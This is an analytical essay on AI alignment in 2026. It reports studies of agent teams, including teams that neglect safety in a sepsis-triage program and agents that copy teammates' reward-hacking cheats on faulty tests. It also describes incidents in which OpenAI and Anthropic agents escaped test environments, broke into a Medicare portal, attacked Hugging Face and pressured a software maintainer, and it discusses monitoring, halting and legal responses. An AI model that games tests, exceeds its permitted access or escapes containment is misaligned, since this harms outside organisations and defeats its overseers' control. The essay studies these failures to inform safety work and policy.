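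Hubinger worries most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company for profit. Such training rewards a model for gathering money and influence, and may give it lasting goals of its own. A model with such goals would have a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody changes them. At the start of 2024, Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. He still considers it the most serious danger, since companies have done little such training yet.

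Hubinger supports automating alignment research but thinks people should still work on the hard problems now. The automated researcher has to be aligned first, which may require solving some of those problems. People who have not worked on them will struggle to judge its answers, and it may need more time than a race between companies allows.

The two agree about most of the evidence but disagree about the order of events. Leike's plan works if AI systems can take over the research while people can still check it. If the hard problems arrive first, the improvements of 2025 are weak evidence of whether developers can deal with them. The 2026 studies strengthen Leike's case on problems where progress can be scored. But Leike reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on research without a score, despite much effort. He hopes to compensate by having models try many ideas and repeat the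 most interesting results.

The time available for alignment research depends partly on decisions made outside the laboratory. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that the existential risk from misalignment depends a great deal on how hard people try, and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce it to 7%. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that models are becoming more aligned, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

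A reader of Leike's essay raised a different objection, about how science corrects itself. Human researchers make different mistakes and criticise one another, but copies of a single model may all make the same mistake. Suppose five reviewers each overlook a certain flaw 20% of the time. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in five if they share a blind spot.

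Anthropic's agents tended to produce similar ideas. In the weak-to-strong experiment, they soon settled on a few approaches unless the researchers had given each a different starting point. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique. The agents still raised their scores, and Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of the agents' ideas and their results. But a benchmark could catch a shared mistake on those tasks, and the hardest alignment research may have no such check.

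## Teams of AI agents that do worse together

Anyone who runs many copies of an aligned model, as Leike hopes to do for alignment research, relies on the copies behaving as well together as one does alone. But developers mostly train and test models one at a time. In 2026 several research groups compared single agents with teams built on the same model, and the teams often did worse, either at serving their users or at following the developer's ethical rules.

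### Four agents and one budget

Suppose four researchers share 100 units of computing overnight. Each asks an agent to run one job, which needs 40 units and is worthless unless it finishes. The jobs are worth 10, 8, 3 and 1 to the laboratory. All four agents start at once, each gets 25 units, and no job finishes. A single agent in charge of all four jobs could have run the two most valuable ones with 80 units, for a total value of 18. Yet none of the four agents did anything its own user would object to. If one agent had stepped aside, the other jobs would still have failed, because each would have had only about 33 units.

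Each agent is aligned by Christiano's definition, because it is trying to do what its operator wants. But the group's four operators want different things, and the definition does not cover that case.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested more realistic versions of this problem. In one, four users shared a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text by which companies meter AI use), but their 92 jobs needed 288 million. The users mentioned deadlines and consequences but did not rank the jobs. The experiment compared one coordinating agent that served everybody with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings and used up to five models. The table gives results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

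| What the users share | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Test machines before a software release | Value of finished changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | Knowing the release manager's priorities |
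| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | A rule against putting off urgent patients |
| A group meal or holiday booking | Whether the order respects one person's request | About twice the team's rate | | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

In the computing task, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and on Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Yet runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so considerate behaviour did not necessarily help the group.

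More communication did not reliably help. Teams did far worse at sharing the computing budget when they could not send messages, but at the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81%) than with them (70%). Clinic teams often failed to act on information they had. In 80% of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and the team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the facts by the end.

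Agents can also fail because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each choose between two resources, A and B, or wait. The group completes all eight jobs only if at least six requests go to A and at least two go to B. If all nine agents reason identically and choose A, the group fails. When the researchers showed each agent in a group a different random number, the share of requests for A hardly changed, but choices within groups varied enough for nine of 24 groups to complete all eight jobs.

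### Teams that share a goal

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found problems even when all the agents were working for the same client rather than for people with competing interests.

They set up a consultancy in which agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and intern emailed one another and wrote a proposal. The ten client requests came from real cases in which US regulators had taken action against a company. One asked how a regional bank could grow and raise its profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had pursued that aim through discriminatory lending and paid $335 million in a settlement. Another AI model scored the proposals for business value and ethics. It scored ethics from 1 to 7, based on the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

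With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals were much better for business, but their ethics scores were 2.92 points lower than a single agent's. The single agent sometimes refused the job, which counted as perfectly ethical. After Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also judged the teams' work less ethical.

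The transcripts suggest why teams did worse than single agents. A single agent worked on the whole problem, but when a manager divided up the work, agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. Some agents with broader roles did object, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and when the agents wrote software for deciding which hospital patients to treat, but not when they built a system for recommending news. The two OpenAI models in the study showed no consistent gap, although one scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", meaning that a group of aligned agents is not automatically aligned.

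### When safety is nobody's job

Some of the same researchers then looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They asked either one agent or a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers) to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

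Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget of $1,000 per patient covered treatment for only 14. No program could treat everyone with sepsis and stay within budget, so the agents had to decide how to trade money against lives.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. So the improvement Shen and colleagues saw with Opus 4.5 did not continue in its successors, though the two studies organised their teams differently. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company could not have predicted its team's behaviour from the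 model's strength or from the team's record on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Each programmer wrote one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data. When they found that it was missing patients, they were also less likely to try to fix it.

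Across the models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The gap fell to 3.9 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and attempted a repair. By this estimate, failures to do these things explain 84% of the gap. But the Claude model that judged the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to find lapses in the bad runs. On the news task, the same lapses consistently helped explain the gap for only one model.

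Having the agents review one another's work often made little difference, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back to the level of single agents. The lead made testing and repairs more common, while the written requirements seem to have made each programmer more cautious.

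### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn to cheat from their teammates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that returned whatever wrong answer the test expected. When agents could open a record of their teammates' work and saw a cheat there marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

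Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Rejecting a teammate's cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw the rejected work still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before approval. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the teammate's cheat had passed, but 82% did if the record showed it had been accepted.

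In new teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when there was no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions explaining that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

Results in larger groups were more mixed. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one cheater. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so copying does not explain all of the cheating. And when the networks moved to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

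The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

### Whether the agents were aligned to begin with

None of these experiments began with agents that researchers had shown to be fully aligned. Großmann, who argues that alignment does not carry over from parts to wholes, concedes this about the group studies he cites, and it is also true of the others. Some of Vaid's agents cheated when alone. In the group-booking task, a Claude model that checked the transcripts found that Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of team runs.

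A defender of the technical framing can therefore answer that the models simply need better training, including training in groups. Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat and the smaller gap with Opus 4.5 in the consultancy both support this.

But it is not obvious what developers should train the sepsis programmers to do. Developers have good reason to want an agent to follow instructions and keep to its assigned task, because an agent that does more than its users asked for can also cause harm. Whether a programmer should repair a colleague's file depends on whether somebody else on the team is responsible for it, which a test of the programmer alone would not reveal.

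### Institutions written as software

The remedies that worked are familiar management practices, including a person in charge, a written standard, a list of priorities and a rule that staff read their messages before placing an order. Weinberg would have called most of these social engineering, but here engineers put them into an agent's instructions and permissions.

That makes organisations much easier to study. Srinivasan and colleagues released software in which a single file sets every agent's role, tools and contacts. A researcher can appoint a safety lead by editing the file, then run the same project about thirty times with the lead and thirty times without, which nobody can do with a hospital. The file gives researchers a standard core to improve, in the terms of Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule, and institutions seldom have one. Großmann cites a 2026 workshop paper by Truong and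 colleagues that goes further and proposes testing whether rules, monitoring and penalties keep agents from overusing shared computing power.

A remedy that works in one setting may fail in another. Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size for Claude teams that shared a computing budget. But when Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings with only a lead allowed to check out, 47% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, barely more than the 46% that succeeded with no change. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. The problem was that agents placed orders before seeing what others had asked for, which a lead could also do.

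Somebody must also have the authority to impose the remedy. A company that runs its own team of agents can appoint a safety lead. If the agents belong to different people, only the owner of the shared budget, the clinic or the ordering service can set rules for all of them. Paliskara and colleagues note that systems that arise on their own may have nobody with that authority.

Whoever writes the rules also decides whom they favour. A lead agent that maximises the total value of finished jobs may leave one researcher with no finished jobs, and the laboratory has to decide whether that is acceptable. Accountability is even harder to build into software. A company can tell an agent that it is responsible for patients' safety, but nobody can sue the agent or end its career if patients die. Courts and regulators would have to hold the people who set up the team accountable instead.

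### From teams to societies

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their own future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. They use the word "alignment" very broadly, for how far any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. Their argument has six steps:

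1. Large social systems such as economies and governments now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence become weaker.
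4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes the others worse. Companies can use economic power to change regulations, for example, and then become richer still.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and might even be unable to keep themselves alive.

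The economy illustrates the second step, which is the most distinctive. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have money mostly because companies need their work. If AI does the work, people no longer earn the wages that let them influence what companies make. Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel argument that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens.

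Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but direct an ever smaller share of economic activity. In the more severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so many people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is growing. The researchers suggest some ways to slow the process but say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

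### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the second and third steps. They do little paid work, yet many democracies look after them because they vote, own property and have legal rights. If AI did most of the work, everyone might live similarly. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply, as in the fifth step, that votes and property rights depend on governments, and that companies with AI-generated wealth would have growing power over those governments. How convincing the whole argument seems depends largely on whether the reader expects people to keep their rights once they are no longer needed.

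Someone could also reply that if everyone had a well-aligned AI adviser, the advisers would foresee the danger and help people prevent it. The computing experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because each agent served its own user and the group still wasted much of its budget. But those teams did better when they had a lead, so good advisers might be enough if people also created an authority that could act on their advice.

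Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and leaves people little say in it. In their account, all the feedback makes matters worse, and none provokes resistance that slows the process. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, perhaps well before the technology is ready, because people act on what they think is coming. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, even if its finances were sound. The "social singularity" of the title is a similar break in society, caused by people expecting very advanced AI.

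Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and work together to stop it, but they mostly answer by describing how economic pressure would weaken that resistance. Jedlička is right that organised opposition deserves more attention, but gives no estimate of how strong it would be, and a social conflict might leave people worse off. The criticism is a reason to think a steady loss of human influence is less likely, but it doesn't show that aligning each system is enough, because in Jedlička's account it is people and their organisations that would change the outcome.

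### Too many reasonable requests

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) make fewer assumptions in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*. They argue that public institutions could fail under the volume of requests even if AI does not replace human labour and every model has good values and does what its user intends.

Government offices depend on the effort it takes to comment on a proposed rule, appeal a decision or ask for records, because it keeps the number of requests low enough for staff to handle. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with records requests, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to searching for documents. Using AI, one person can produce thousands of different, plausible requests with almost no effort. The law often requires the office to process them.

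Suppose a government office can read 500 comments, and 500 people send one each. If a few people ask an AI assistant to write 50 different comments, they get more of the office's attention, so the others have a reason to do the same. Once everybody sends 50, the office has 25,000 comments and can read only 2%. If it picks them at random, about 36% of people will have none of their comments read, whereas before the office read everyone's. Each assistant did what its user asked, and no single comment would fail a safety test. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a congestion game, where the shared resource is the state's attention.

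The office could use AI to sort the comments, but then the system's errors would determine who gets heard. The office could also make commenting harder, but that would exclude some people with something important to say.

People working without advanced AI caused the Maricopa flood, so it shows that offices are vulnerable, but not that AI has already overwhelmed one. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) also says that agents acting for individuals may substantially increase demand for public services. Some of that demand would be welcome, because it would come from people who are entitled to help but currently give up on the forms. If an office responded by making its forms difficult again, it would deter those people too.

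## The agent incidents of 2026 and the response to them

The cheating and neglect in these experiments could not cause harm outside them. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI responded mainly by containing and monitoring its models more closely. Governments wanted to know how the companies had run their tests and why they had said so little about the failures.

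### The Medicare breach

An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed.

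OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept its access. But the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, which the prime minister counted as 84 days after the breach. OpenAI caused most of the delay, though the government also caused some.

| Stage | Time | Reason for the delay | What might have shortened it |
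|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | About 8 weeks | OpenAI found it only in a later review of old runs | Closer monitoring of agents at work |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | About 4 weeks | OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first | A duty to report early findings |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Staff read the inbox once a day and had to confirm the flaw | A channel for urgent reports |

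OpenAI started the review, which covered billions of training and test runs, after a more serious incident in July. The email went to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post based partly on the Guardian's reporting, describes the email as five paragraphs long and signed "Best". OpenAI offered a briefing, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September. OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

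The delay mattered even though the agent did little damage. Services Australia tested the portal in September and confirmed that the flaw was still there, so other intruders could have used it throughout the summer, including the four weeks when OpenAI knew about it but the agency did not.

### The wider set of cases

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most of them, like the Medicare breach, dated from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A month later California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of at least 80 cases (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches*, 2026).

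The July incident that led to OpenAI's review was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The agents escaped the test environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that around 1,200 agents used a message board. Hundreds of them joined the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

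METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and called this a "misalignment incident". According to the findings Großmann quotes, the agents described the attack in their messages as outside the intended scope but went ahead. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Vaid's agents similarly cheated far more often after seeing a teammate get away with it.

Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In a separate test in July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

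It then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, though when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. The model could evidently recognise the harm, so teaching it more about ethics would probably not have helped. Newer Claude models attacked less, which suggests that training can reduce the problem. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they believe a situation is real.

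### Misaligned agents or a careless company

California Attorney General Rob Bonta offers a different explanation of the Hugging Face attack in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and he blames a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. No court has ruled on these claims.

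METR's explanation and Bonta's are compatible. If a laboratory keeps a dangerous animal behind a weak fence, both the animal's behaviour and the fence help to explain an attack. But someone who accepts only METR's explanation will want better training methods, while someone who accepts only Bonta's will want a court to supervise the company.

Großmann warns that people can call almost any bad outcome misalignment if they decide afterwards what the developers intended. He wants people to judge a system against aims that its developers fixed beforehand. The Hugging Face attack still counts as misalignment by that test, since the agents described the limit before they crossed it. But calling it misalignment does not excuse the developers, who had reason to expect such behaviour and were responsible for containing it.

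An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news site, says the real story is "economics, geopolitics and governance", and points out that OpenAI was preparing for a possible trillion-dollar stock market listing. The expert also draws a technical lesson, that developers have to evaluate everything an agent does during a task, because the danger came from a series of actions and a single output or benchmark score cannot reveal it.

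### Sorting the responses

The main responses as of early December 2026 fall into three groups. The last column shows who decides whether each measure is good enough.

| Kind | Response | Stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Training OpenAI's strongest models without live internet access | In use | OpenAI |
| Technical | Monitoring agents and halting them centrally | In use | OpenAI |
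| Technical | More alignment training, earlier in development | In use | OpenAI |
| Organisational | Pauses in August and September | Ended | OpenAI |
| Organisational | Safety reviews between stages of development | In use | OpenAI, with some outside testing |
| Organisational | Safety cases | Early guidelines | OpenAI |
| Legal | California's lawsuit | Filed on 16 November | A state court |
| Legal | European Union inquiries | Commission studying the companies' replies | The European Commission |
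| Legal | An Australian AI safety law | Planned for 2027 | Parliament |
| Legal | US rules on testing, blocking and waiting | Proposed | Congress and the president |

OpenAI could put the technical and organisational measures into effect within weeks because it needed nobody's permission, and it does not need permission to relax them either. The legal measures take much longer, and by December most of them had produced only questions and accusations.

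### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

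That policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had failed to give its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it promised, but this time it acted on its commitment, at what it called great cost. The commitment to pause was harder to reinterpret because the policy named a definite trigger, whereas the 20% had been left undefined. Still, OpenAI decided for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold and how long to pause, and it announced that it would revise the policy.

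Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it thought riskiest, which left other runs unmonitored. The August rules required monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models used tools. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough AI investigators, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

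OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing needed to run it. This is a clear example of an alignment tax, because a company that monitors its models has fewer chips left for other work than a rival that does not.

The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had gained limited internet access, and the company's own monitors detected it. In July, OpenAI had learned of the incident only when the victim reported it, so the new monitoring seems to have worked at least once, though one detection doesn't show how many cases it misses.

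Other companies did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. A sceptic could reasonably have asked for evidence, since a Claude model had also attacked outside organisations that summer.

### Halting, staged review and safety cases

On 18 November, OpenAI set out its longer-term rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its strongest models without live internet access, and teams of its own models test the barriers by trying to get out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company did not claim its barriers were impossible to breach. If a research model does reach the internet, the system automatically alerts staff and pauses the work.

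OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system for doing this. The system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it stops the output if it fails itself. By Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule this is a good technological fix, because the system contains nearly everything needed to carry out a halt. But the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide, which could be half an hour under the August rules. Someone with a deadline may also prefer to believe that an alarm is false.

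The staged reviews are meant to slow such people down. A model must pass one review before OpenAI's employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before the public can use it. The first review checks whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors would notice if it did something unsafe. The model may then have access to the internet and company systems when employees use it, so its isolation ends well before its release. OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

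OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power are used to reading them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that those for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. It thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning.

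A safety case can improve a decision even if only the company reads it, since staff have to state their assumptions and look for gaps. In aviation, though, the manufacturer has to persuade a regulator that can refuse approval. OpenAI has some outside testing. On the day California sued it, the company announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during tests before release (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*), but a company that selects its own evaluators can also replace them.

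### Whether European law covers research

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October, after it judged the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the subjects as security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

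Bloomberg then reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

It may not be able to use that power here, because the AI Act exempts research. Some lawyers argue that both companies' incidents happened during testing and therefore fall outside the law. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and the people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

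The exemption makes sense for research that stays in the laboratory. Without it, a university group might have to answer to a product regulator while still doing research. But Hugging Face took no part in OpenAI's research and had not agreed to the risk. If the lawyers are right, Europe can punish a company for selling a model it tested badly, but not for a test that damages somebody else's systems. Legislators could close this gap by exempting only research that stays contained, though companies would then have a reason to hide small escapes unless the law also required them to report them.

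### Proposals to pace development

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Axios reported in August that the leading companies had also endorsed the idea, but none had stopped.

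Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block training it considered too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan falls far short of the worldwide halt MIRI wants.

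OpenAI has made similar proposals. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require AI developers, and the businesses that run and use their models, to secure the systems they control. A later post proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and would require developers to prove their safeguards at each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a laboratory which holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

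In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford inspectors, lawyers and extra computing for monitoring more easily than a new competitor. They also know the most about testing their own models, so officials would probably rely on them when setting thresholds. Several rivals support the call, perhaps because they see the same danger or because they would all benefit from keeping newcomers out.

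In the plan's favour, it would bind Anthropic and its largest rivals first. A waiting period would most hurt the company with the strongest model, because competitors below the threshold could use those months to catch up. A government with the power to block training could also use that power against the companies that asked for it. Rules that an industry helps to write are not always bad. For example, American carmakers' engineers wrote the standard for door latches that the government later adopted almost unchanged.

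Sacks's charge will be easier to judge once there is a detailed bill. If it exempts small developers, lets officials choose the evaluators and requires their results to be published, it will be hard to describe as protection for Anthropic. If the companies choose the evaluators and every newcomer has to pay for them, he will have a good case.

A waiting period is also useful only if somebody uses it to look for problems. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, which is close to the shorter of Amodei's two periods. But most of those weeks passed before it began the review. Without the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI might have waited 90 days and found nothing.

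### What better alignment would have prevented

An agent that fully shared OpenAI's intentions would have given up on the Medicare data or told its operator that the figures were not public. Better alignment could in principle have prevented all of these breaches, while a duty to disclose them would have applied only afterward. This is the best argument for the technical framing in these cases, and OpenAI has acted on it by applying its alignment methods at more stages of training.

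But many of the agents were experimental versions still in training or testing. A company cannot rely on a model's good character until it has finished forming that character, so it needs containment and monitoring in the meantime. Tests of hacking skill add a further difficulty because the agent has to attack its assigned target as hard as it can and leave everything else alone. Developers also remove some of its usual restraints for these tests to see what it can do.

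The large number of runs is also a problem. Großmann points out that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk when there are enough opportunities for them. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Eighty failures in one billion runs would be one in 12.5 million. If better training made such failures ten times rarer, a company running as many agents would still have eight. These figures illustrate only the scale, because the 80 cases may not all come from that review, and the review may have missed some.

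OpenAI sent its email four weeks after it recorded the Medicare breach, and no alignment method would have shortened that delay. The agent was no longer involved by then, and people at OpenAI were deciding when to tell another organisation about a flaw in its systems. OpenAI is training its models to be more honest about their actions, and an honest agent might have reported the breach in June, but it would have reported it to OpenAI. Under the November rules, employees can flag an incident for publication, but if they disagree about it, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides.

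A law setting a deadline for telling the victim would have been useful in June only if it also required monitoring, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Most of the 19 published cases came before the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had found them as they happened and had been required to report them, both the company and outsiders would have had several weeks' warning that its test environments leaked. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would then have called off the July test, since California alleges that it overlooked warning signs it already had. An outside authority with the power to stop the test would not have had to rely on the company's judgement.

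Such an authority would need to be competent as well as independent. The UK's AI Security Institute is a public body that tests dangerous models, yet its own test reached a real software project. Services Australia left OpenAI's warning unread for a day and a half. Bonta can subpoena documents, but he complains that OpenAI sent him mostly public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Still, his office got the company to admit that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, a figure that OpenAI's published cases had not revealed.

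## Which parts of alignment are technical and which depend on institutions

The breaches of 2026 had both technical and institutional causes, as did most of the older failures. Nearly always, a technique did part of the job and people had to do the rest, which was much harder in some cases than in others. A law could make drivers wear seat belts, but Kentucky's judges were free to ignore a recommendation, and OpenAI never defined the computing power it had promised. In Peru, nobody could even specify what teachers needed to do with the laptops.

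Alignment combines several tasks that differ in the same way. It helps to separate five:

1. Making a system do what its operator intends.
2. Checking that it does.
3. Choosing whose intentions count.
4. Paying for safety when rivals do not.
5. Handling the effects of many systems at once.

The table applies Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules to each of them.

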